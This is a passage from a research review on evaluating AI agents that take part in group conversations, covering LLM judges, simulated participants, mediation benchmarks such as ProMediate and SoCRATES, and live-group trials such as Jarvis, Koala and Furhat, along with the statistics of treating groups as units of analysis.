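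Qwen was a weak comparison, however, since people ranked it last and every judge ranked it nearly last. The result therefore shows only that order mattered less than the difference between GPT-5.1 and Qwen. Comparing each GPT-5.1 conversation with its own scrambled copy would have shown whether order mattered at all. The study also reports no human ratings of the scrambled conversations.

These results all come from ten topics, three speakers and very short turns. The people agreed with one another only modestly, so the judges had no uniform human preference to match. The judge models are also several releases old as of late 2026.

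### Questions a judge can answer

Judges do much better on narrow questions. Ma and colleagues report that in Duplex-MPE, human reviewers agreed with the judge in 99 of 100 cases on whether a spoken answer was correct, and almost as often on whether a remark was just an acknowledgement. The judge has a reference answer for the first question and only a few words to classify for the second. Ruzzetti and colleagues had similar success with a judge that looked for leaked secrets, where the notes stated the secret.

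Agreement between language model judges and people falls as the question depends more on taste. Shih and colleagues asked a judge whether an agent's contribution to a group discussion was appropriate. On 280 cases, the judge reached a kappa of 0.65 with the majority of three people, who agreed with one another somewhat better (alpha 0.75). "Which conversation do you prefer?" has no stated criterion, so style can easily influence the answer.

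Questions about groups can be hard to judge even when they sound precise. *Don't Stop the Multi-Party!* (2025) had people and a language model rate 96 generated group chats. Agreement was highest on whether each speaker's opinions stayed consistent and much lower on whether the listed addressees of a message were too vague. An evaluator testing whether an agent understood whom a speaker was addressing should compare the agent's answer with a human label instead of asking a judge for an impression.

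Better instructions can bring a language model's judgments closer to people's. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a judge to choose between two actions by an AI facilitator, an agent that helps a group of three hold a discussion. With their first set of instructions, the judge's agreement with people was 0.29, measured by kappa. After they revised the instructions and split the judgment into two stages, kappa reached 0.70 on 50 decision points that 20 people had also judged. If they used those same 50 points to guide the revisions, 0.70 somewhat overstates the agreement.

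They then used the judge to improve the facilitator's rules, so the facilitator could pick up any bias in the judge. The judge preferred the resulting facilitator to hand-written ones in 61.4% of comparisons, with ties counted as half, but people in live groups rated it no better as a facilitator. The researchers attribute this to the judge looking at one decision at a time. Staying silent may be the better choice at each of twenty moments, but a facilitator that stays silent through all of them may seem to serve no purpose.

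Agreement among several judges can't replace a check against people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the scoring instructions of three benchmarks without seeing any human labels. Five judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. In the study by Samanta and colleagues, all three judges favoured GPT-5.1, so a majority vote would have been just as one-sided.

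A judge's scores can correlate highly with people's even if the judge is useless for choosing between two similar agents. For *MultiTalk*, two judges scored speech from five models, and their scores for multi-party skills had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.77 with people's. If some of the five models were much better than others, a judge could achieve much of that correlation by telling good models from bad ones.

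Language models are safest as judges on questions that can be answered from the transcript or a reference, and on which people agree when asked separately. Many measures of group conversation don't need a judge. A program can check whether the agent stayed silent after Ruth asked Omar a question, or measure how long it kept talking after someone else had answered.

### Simulated people are too tidy

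When one model plays every participant, the conversation tends to be unrealistically smooth. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) gave models 30 turns of a real meeting or debate and had them write the next 30 for all the participants. They did this for 300 conversations and compared the results with what people had actually said next. An LLM judge, o4-mini, rated each continuation from 1 to 10 for consistency and collaborativeness. It also marked every turn that showed one of ten inconsistent or uncollaborative behaviours, such as misunderstanding someone, interrupting, going off topic or dodging a question.

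The table shows the overall ratings when the models wrote one turn at a time.

| Who wrote the 30 turns | Consistency | Collaborativeness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for human-like talk | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.1, asked for human-like talk | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, asked for human-like talk | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1, given the list of ten behaviours | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1, given the list of ten behaviours | 4.6 | 4.5 |
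| GPT-4.1, trained on human conversations | 5.3 | 5.7 |

With a simple prompt, the untidy behaviours almost disappeared. A longer prompt listed these behaviours and asked for as many as had appeared earlier in the conversation, but GPT-4.1 produced far too many. When GPT-4.1 wrote all 30 turns at once, the longer prompt had almost no effect, and the ratings went back up to 9.3 and 9.4.

The trained version of GPT-4.1 doesn't solve the problem, even though its ratings almost exactly match people's. Turn-by-turn counts show that it repeats itself far more than people do, and in one simulated design meeting five turns in a row do nothing but agree. GPT-5.1 with the list also comes close to the human ratings, but in one of its academic meetings the students repeatedly misunderstand the professor. A single score for the whole conversation doesn't capture these differences.

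The counts contain errors because a judge made them. Five people who checked 1,080 turns marked about 33 interruptions on average, while the judge marked 12. The judge also marked 42 turns as having unclear intent, compared with about 10 for the people. The gap between human and simulated talk is probably too large for these errors to explain, but they make the exact frequencies doubtful. Kamoi and colleagues had also first removed fillers and needless repetition from the business and academic transcripts, so the human talk was tidier than real speech.

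Simulated participants make a test too easy when they write more clearly than real people do. A simulated Kasia would probably write "I prefer the second flat because it has heating" instead of "the second", so the agent wouldn't have to work out what she meant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured this effect in two-party customer service. Agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered all the relevant information and tolerated the agent's mistakes.

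Better simulations can look real. *ThreadBench* (2026) builds on 9,817 Reddit discussions. Its best method plans how a thread will grow before writing it, and the 436 human raters did not distinguish its threads from real ones in 78.7% of pairs. That is encouraging for generating realistic text, but testing an agent also requires simulated people who react to it as real people would, and raters can't judge that from a finished thread.

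### A mediator among simulated negotiators

ProMediate uses language models both as judges and as simulated participants. Its six cases, such as a drug company and a health insurer settling a contract, come from teaching materials of Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Claude Sonnet 4 plays every party, and each party has a ranked list of preferences on every topic. The mediator can step in at any turn. If it stays silent, the simulated party with the strongest motivation to speak goes next.

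The parties are accommodating or avoiding at the easy level, have no set style at the medium level, and compete at the hard level. The researchers compared negotiations with no mediator, with a generic one that follows two simple prompts, and with a "socially intelligent" one that looks for breakdowns, such as anger or people talking past each other, and chooses among several strategies.

To measure progress, GPT-4.1 works out each party's position on a topic whenever that party mentions it, and carries the old position forward otherwise. It then scores how far each pair of parties agrees, from 0 to 1, and the scores are averaged over pairs and topics. The main result is

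consensus change = average agreement over the last 10 turns − average agreement over the first 10 turns

Each figure below is an average of 30 runs, in percentage points.

| Parties' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
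| Average of the four | 13.6 | 13.1 | 14.5 |

Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues emphasise the result for competing parties, where the social mediator beat the generic one by 3.6 points. With avoiding parties, both mediators did worse than no mediator. Averaged over the four styles, the social mediator added about one point, which could well be due to chance.

With competing parties, the social mediator also responded faster when agreement dropped, after 3.7 seconds against 16.0. The paper defines this delay as a number of turns but reports it in seconds. It defines the delay as infinite when the mediator never responds, so the averages must leave those cases out. A mediator that ignored most conflicts and reacted quickly to the rest would therefore have a short average delay.

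The paper also reports a "mediator intelligence" score, which is GPT-4.1's rating of how well each intervention addresses the group's problems. The score had practically no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement then improved. The researchers suggest that stubborn parties reject good advice, and that a good mediator sometimes has to bring disagreements into the open first. Another possible explanation is that the rating doesn't measure good mediation. In a comparison of three models on one case, GPT-4.1 gave a mediator built on the same model 4.8 out of 5. Mediators built on o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 got 3.9 and 3.8, although the o4-mini mediator achieved slightly more consensus than the GPT-4.1 one. This looks like the bias that GPT-5.2 showed towards GPT-5.1.

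### Checking the judge and the simulation

Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues checked ProMediate's judge against human judgments. People accepted 83.5% of the positions it had extracted and agreed with it in 91% of cases about which of two excerpts showed more consensus. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *SoCRATES*. Two experts rated agreement in 1,844 short exchanges from mediated disputes, and ProMediate's method correlated with their ratings at only 0.37. Telling a high-consensus excerpt from a low one is much easier than tracking how agreement changes.

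The problem seems to be that the judge scores every topic after every turn, including topics nobody is discussing. Yun and colleagues have their judge find the turns that affect a topic, score only those, and keep the previous score otherwise. This raised the correlation with experts to 0.82. The same change would suit the Porto chat, where a joke about salami shouldn't alter the score for agreement about the flats.

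SoCRATES has 40 disputes, and its designers kept only cases in which the simulated parties failed to agree three times without help. It measures how much of the remaining disagreement a mediator removes:

consensus gain = (agreement with mediator − agreement without) ÷ (1 − agreement without)

If agreement is 0.40 without a mediator and 0.60 with one, the gain is a third. The best of eight mediators, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged a gain of 34.4%. None of the eight is a large proprietary model, so stronger mediators may do better.

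Simulation's main advantage is that researchers can rerun the same dispute with one thing changed, which is impossible with people who remember the first attempt. For instance, Yun and colleagues varied the parties' tempers and found that every mediator did worse when both sides were easily provoked. To check that the settings worked, they showed people two conversations and asked them to identify the more reactive party. People were right 87% of the time when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the roles and 70% when Qwen3-30B did.

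That check shows that the model can act angry on request, but not that an angry person would respond to a mediator as an angry DeepSeek does. To find out, researchers would have to run the same disputes with groups of people and see whether the same mediators do better.

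## Trials with live groups

A recorded conversation stays the same whatever the agent does. If the agent speaks after message 8, message 9 is still what somebody wrote without having read the agent's contribution. An evaluator can therefore use the recording to check whether the agent was right about the addressee, the timing or the facts, but not whether speaking helped.

A recording shows only what a group did without the agent, so a replay can't show how the agent would have changed the discussion. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Kasia try the card puzzle from *DeliData*, and after eight messages they have settled on the wrong answer, A and 6. In the recording, Kasia then asks what the 6 could tell them, and by message 20 all three understand why the answer is A and 5. In a replay, the agent writes "it's A and 5" after message 8. The hint would score well because it is correct and comes twelve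 messages before the group's own solution. In a live group, Kasia might then never ask her question, and the group would have an answer they couldn't explain. But the same hint would be welcome in a group that would otherwise have stuck with A and 6.

Trials with live groups can show how people respond to an agent's messages. Ideally, they compare groups that have the agent with groups that don't. Asking people afterwards where a message would have fitted, as in PITCH, doesn't show what effect the message would have had. Simulated groups do respond to the agent, but perhaps not as people would.

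### An agent whose corrections can be checked

*Jarvis* reports a replay study and a live study of the same spoken agent. The agent reads a document before a Zoom meeting and then follows the discussion. It speaks up when someone misstates a fact in the document or when nobody can supply one. It normally waits until it has detected the same problem twice, which gives people a chance to fix it themselves. Because the agent relies only on the document, the researchers can check each intervention against the text.

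The replay used synthetic discussions of research papers. In some of them, a speaker made a false claim and corrected it two turns later, and the agent stayed silent after 97% of these corrections. Without the waiting and the check for corrections, the agent spoke too soon 80% of the time. The scripted speakers still corrected themselves after the agent spoke, whereas live speakers would have had nothing left to correct.

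In the live study, 23 participants discussed one of two papers in 14 sessions. A researcher led every session and deliberately made false statements. The reported session sizes add up to 23 only if they include this researcher, so five sessions must have had a single participant, the researcher and the agent. The researchers counted 223 problems the agent could have reacted to:

| Who dealt with the problem first | Planted errors | Spontaneous errors | Unanswered questions |
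|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 52 | 19 | 84 |
| A participant | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Nobody | 22 | 9 | 18 |

The agent prepared 164 interventions, 85% of them within two turns of the problem. Of these, 148 matched the paper, 15 were partly right and one was wrong. Excluding problems that people solved first, the agent dealt with 70% of the planted errors and 82% of the questions, compared with 77% and 91% in the replay. The live figures slightly overstate the agent's performance because they count all the interventions it prepared, including 30 it never delivered.

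The study had no sessions without the agent, so nobody knows how many of these problems people would have solved on their own. Participants solved the problem before the agent did in only 19 cases, but they knew that some errors were deliberate and may have left them to the agent.

A live study can also reveal behaviour that scripted tests leave out. In one mode, the agent raised its hand and waited for permission to speak while its answer was already on the screen. Participants sometimes read the answer and said it before the agent could. Ten participants preferred this mode, five preferred an agent that simply spoke, and eight said it depended. But participants always tried the hand-raising mode second, so they may have liked it better partly because they had got used to the agent. One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected repeatedly, a problem that a check against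 the document would miss.

### Better-informed groups, and better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared groups with and without an agent. The 281 groups of five each chose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. This was a hidden profile task, in which each member saw only some of the 30 facts about the cities. With +1 for each good fact and −1 for each bad one, Eldoron scored 6 points on the full list, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But Myloria scored highest on each member's own list, so a group could find the best city only by pooling what its members knew.

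The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions: no help, a single message asking everyone to share what they knew, a sixth person as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. Neither the human facilitator nor GPT-4o had any of the facts.

| Share of groups | No help | One message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
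|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

GPT-4o got more people to contribute, and the groups it helped mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, but they didn't choose better. In most of the groups with GPT-4o, the facts mentioned already favored Eldoron, but fewer than a quarter picked it, so the members must have failed to weigh what they had heard. Measuring only the information shared would have made GPT-4o look successful.

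With 70 groups in each condition, the estimate of how GPT-4o affects decisions is imprecise. Compared with no help, GPT-4o could plausibly make decisions anywhere from 23 points worse to 6 points better, so a large improvement is unlikely but a small one is possible.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a large improvement when GPT-5 helped groups of three choose the best of three job candidates. After new messages, GPT-5 rated how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another candidate, and it acted only if the highest-rated action scored above 70 out of 100. In some of the 138 groups it wrote to everyone, and in others to each member privately. Without GPT-5, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose the best candidate. In each of the two versions with GPT-5, 26 of 46 did (57%). The plausible range for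 the gain is wide, from about 4 to 44 percentage points.

The trials differ in so many ways that it's hard to say why their results differ. GPT-5 is a newer model than GPT-4o, and it chose when to step in, while GPT-4o wrote on a schedule. The hiring task was also easier. In the city task, all five members started by favouring the same wrong answer. In the hiring task, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so one member presumably started with the right one.

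The two trials also measured correct decisions differently. Alsobay and colleagues used the majority's answer, while Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. An agent could raise the score on the second measure just by persuading a lone dissenter to join the other two. Groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose.

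### Letting the group control the agent

Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations*, studied what people want from a Slack agent called Koala. Six groups of three IBM colleagues brainstormed for three minutes at a time, first without Koala, then with a version that answered only when addressed, and finally with one that decided for itself when to contribute.

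Koala produced 73% of all the ideas in the rounds it took part in and a third of the ideas the groups picked as their best. Thirteen of the 18 participants preferred the version that waited to be asked, and nobody preferred working without Koala. Many found the version that spoke freely distracting, and one compared it to "a pedantic student who wouldn't create space for others to participate". Another said that their group had started by asking Koala for the answer and then mostly narrowed down its choices. As with the early hint, the agent's answers replaced some of the group's own thinking, and the number of ideas doesn't measure that loss.

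Nine months later, 14 of the same people tried a new version of Koala with a control panel that let any member switch off unrequested contributions or change how valuable a message had to be before Koala posted it. Participants rated the controls 4.46 out of 5 for usefulness, but no group switched Koala back to answering only on request. Only one person changed the settings on their own initiative, and afterwards worried about having imposed on a colleague, who hadn't minded. Three groups moved Koala's replies into side threads to reduce distraction, but found this more distracting.

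People also said that the new Koala interrupted less. But it used a newer model and a new prompt, and people were meeting Koala for the second time, so the improvement can't be traced to any one change. Differences between the three versions in the first study can't be traced to a single cause either, because every group met them in the same order.

Without a control panel, people have to manage an agent by talking to it. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), a study of pairs in discussion with a speaking agent, one participant told it to "hold up" and wait for its turn. Pairs also asked the agent to confirm things they already agreed on, which gave it more room to push its own agenda. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred a meeting agent that asked before stepping in to one that acted by itself. They still explained away its criticism,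 so a preference for an agent doesn't show that it changed anything.

### A robot with two people

In *Multi-party open-ended conversation with a social robot* (2026), Abbo, Pinto-Bernal and colleagues had 15 pairs of acquaintances talk with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. In one condition, each person held a separate conversation with the robot, and in the other, both people talked with it together. GPT-3.5 generated the robot's replies.

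The robot directed its replies to the right person 92.6% of the time in separate conversations and 79.3% in the shared one. In shared conversation it identified the speaker correctly 80% of the time by face but only 18% by voice, mostly because it couldn't match the voice to anyone. In one exchange, the robot asked a cyclist a question, and the other participant interrupted to ask about mountain biking. The robot responded to the new topic but addressed the cyclist as if he or she had raised it.

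The robot took 1.35 seconds on average to start replying, and sometimes nearly five, by which time people had often moved on. It performed worse in the shared conversation than in the separate ones, but it gave more people a sense of social presence (20 of 30, compared with 15 of 30).

In a questionnaire, 18 of 30 people said that the robot had interrupted them or their partner in the shared conversation, compared with 17 of 30 for separate conversations, a difference of one answer. The article's text presents the first result as interruptions or overlaps in 60% of turns, but neither figure measures how often the robot interrupted.

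In Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2025), *Strategies for Controlling the Conversation Dynamics in Multi-Party Human-Robot Interaction*, robots that tried to steer a group got people to participate more evenly and split into fewer subgroups. User experience didn't differ significantly from the baseline, but some people may still have minded, since a questionnaire can miss a small effect or one that falls on a single person.

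### An average can hide one silenced member

These trials measure success in several ways, and each measure leaves something out.

| Outcome | How the trials measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | Whether the group chose the best option | Choices with no right answer, such as which flat to rent |
| Information shared | How many known facts members mention | Whether anyone used the facts |
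| Balance | The fewest new facts any member adds | Whether quieter people wanted to say more |
| Interruptions | Whether participants recall any | How often they happened, and to whom |
| Satisfaction | Ratings from each member, usually averaged | One unhappy member |

The smallest contribution in a group is more informative for this purpose than speaker entropy because it measures how much the person most likely to be left out contributed. With GPT-4o, the smallest contribution rose by an average of 0.41 facts compared with groups that had no help, while the largest didn't change significantly.

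A group's mean satisfaction rating can also hide an unhappy member like Kasia, whom the agent talked over in the Porto chat. Ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1 average 4, as do four ratings of 4. Also reporting each group's lowest rating, here 1 and 4, would show the difference. However, the lowest rating tends to fall as groups grow, and one habitually harsh rater can determine it. Comparing groups of the same size and assigning the agent to them at random mostly solves these problems.

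Trial data may omit members who stayed silent. Alsobay et al. and Córdova et al. both excluded groups in which someone never wrote a message. The rule is sensible for a task in which one person may hold the decisive fact, and both teams announced it in advance. But it removes the groups in which an agent that encourages quiet people failed most completely, and any in which the agent itself discouraged someone from writing.

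### How many observations a group provides

Four people in one conversation hear the same jokes and put up with the same interruptions, so their ratings tend to resemble one another. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if members of the same group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always give the same answer. For groups of size m,

effective number of observations = number of people ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

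The formula follows from the variance of a group's average rating. If single ratings have variance σ², the average of m ratings has variance (σ² ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ). With ρ at 0, averaging four ratings cuts the variance to a quarter. With ρ at 1, it changes nothing, because the other three ratings only repeat the first. Thirty groups of four have 120 members, but they are worth fewer observations:

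| ρ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective observations | 120 | 92 | 63 | 48 | 35 | 30 |

When members' outcomes are strongly correlated, a trial of 120 people in 30 groups of four has closer to 30 independent observations than 120. If the outcome is a joint decision, each group contributes only one observation. With ρ at 0.8, treating the 120 people as independent would make the margin of error about 1.8 times too small. A difference that appeared to be three standard errors from zero would be only about 1.6, which chance could easily produce.

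The simplest remedy is to treat the group as the unit of analysis. Alsobay and colleagues averaged the ratings within each group before comparing conditions, and Córdova and colleagues adjusted their margins of error to account for people being in the same group. Using each group's lowest rating works equally well because it also gives one number per group.

The smaller studies need more caution because several of their observations can come from the same conversation or session. Abbo and colleagues report 30 people per condition, but two partners who say whether the robot interrupted either of them are describing the same conversation. The 18 preferences about Koala come from six groups. The 164 interventions in *Jarvis* come from 14 sessions, all led by the same researcher, whose errors may have been easier or harder to catch than other people's.

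### Cost, novelty and repetition

Treating the group as the unit of analysis makes live trials expensive. A trial would need about 350 groups with the agent and 350 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 30% to 40%. In groups of four, that is 2,800 people. At the $3.75 each that Alsobay and colleagues paid, participants would cost about $10,500, not counting replacements for groups that break up before finishing.

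Many trials exclude whole groups, because one person's departure can spoil the data for everybody. Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 of 186 groups, 42 of them because somebody didn't cast a final vote. Alsobay and colleagues excluded 36 of 317. If people leave because the agent annoys them, the groups that remain will make it look better than it is, so a trial should report exclusions for each condition. Alsobay and colleagues reported losing seven groups in each condition except the one with a human facilitator, where they lost 15.

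Novelty can also distort results in either direction. Nearly three quarters of the people who met Furhat had never used a social robot, and they talked with it for about 12 minutes per condition. People who enjoy a robot for that long may be bored by the third meeting, or they may learn when it is about to speak and stop talking over it. In the city trial, people tended to prefer whichever kind of facilitation they had just experienced, so their stated preferences may partly reflect familiarity.

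Live trials are also hard to repeat. A group that has discovered the best city can't discover it again, and a new group will have a different conversation. The models change too, as Koala's did between its two studies. Alsobay and colleagues have published their software and all 14,343 messages, so others can run the same procedure with new people. Testing a new facilitator on those messages would be replay, because the recorded participants can't respond to it.

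Replay takes far fewer resources than live groups to reject agents that answer questions meant for Omar, get facts wrong or talk constantly, and it gives every version the same conversation. It therefore makes sense to use replay first and test only the one or two remaining versions with live groups. Testing the early hint would then take a fairly small addition to the usual design. Researchers could give the hint to a random half of the groups, then have every member solve a similar puzzle alone, without the agent. If the hint stopped people from working out the answer themselves, those who received it should do worse on the second puzzle.
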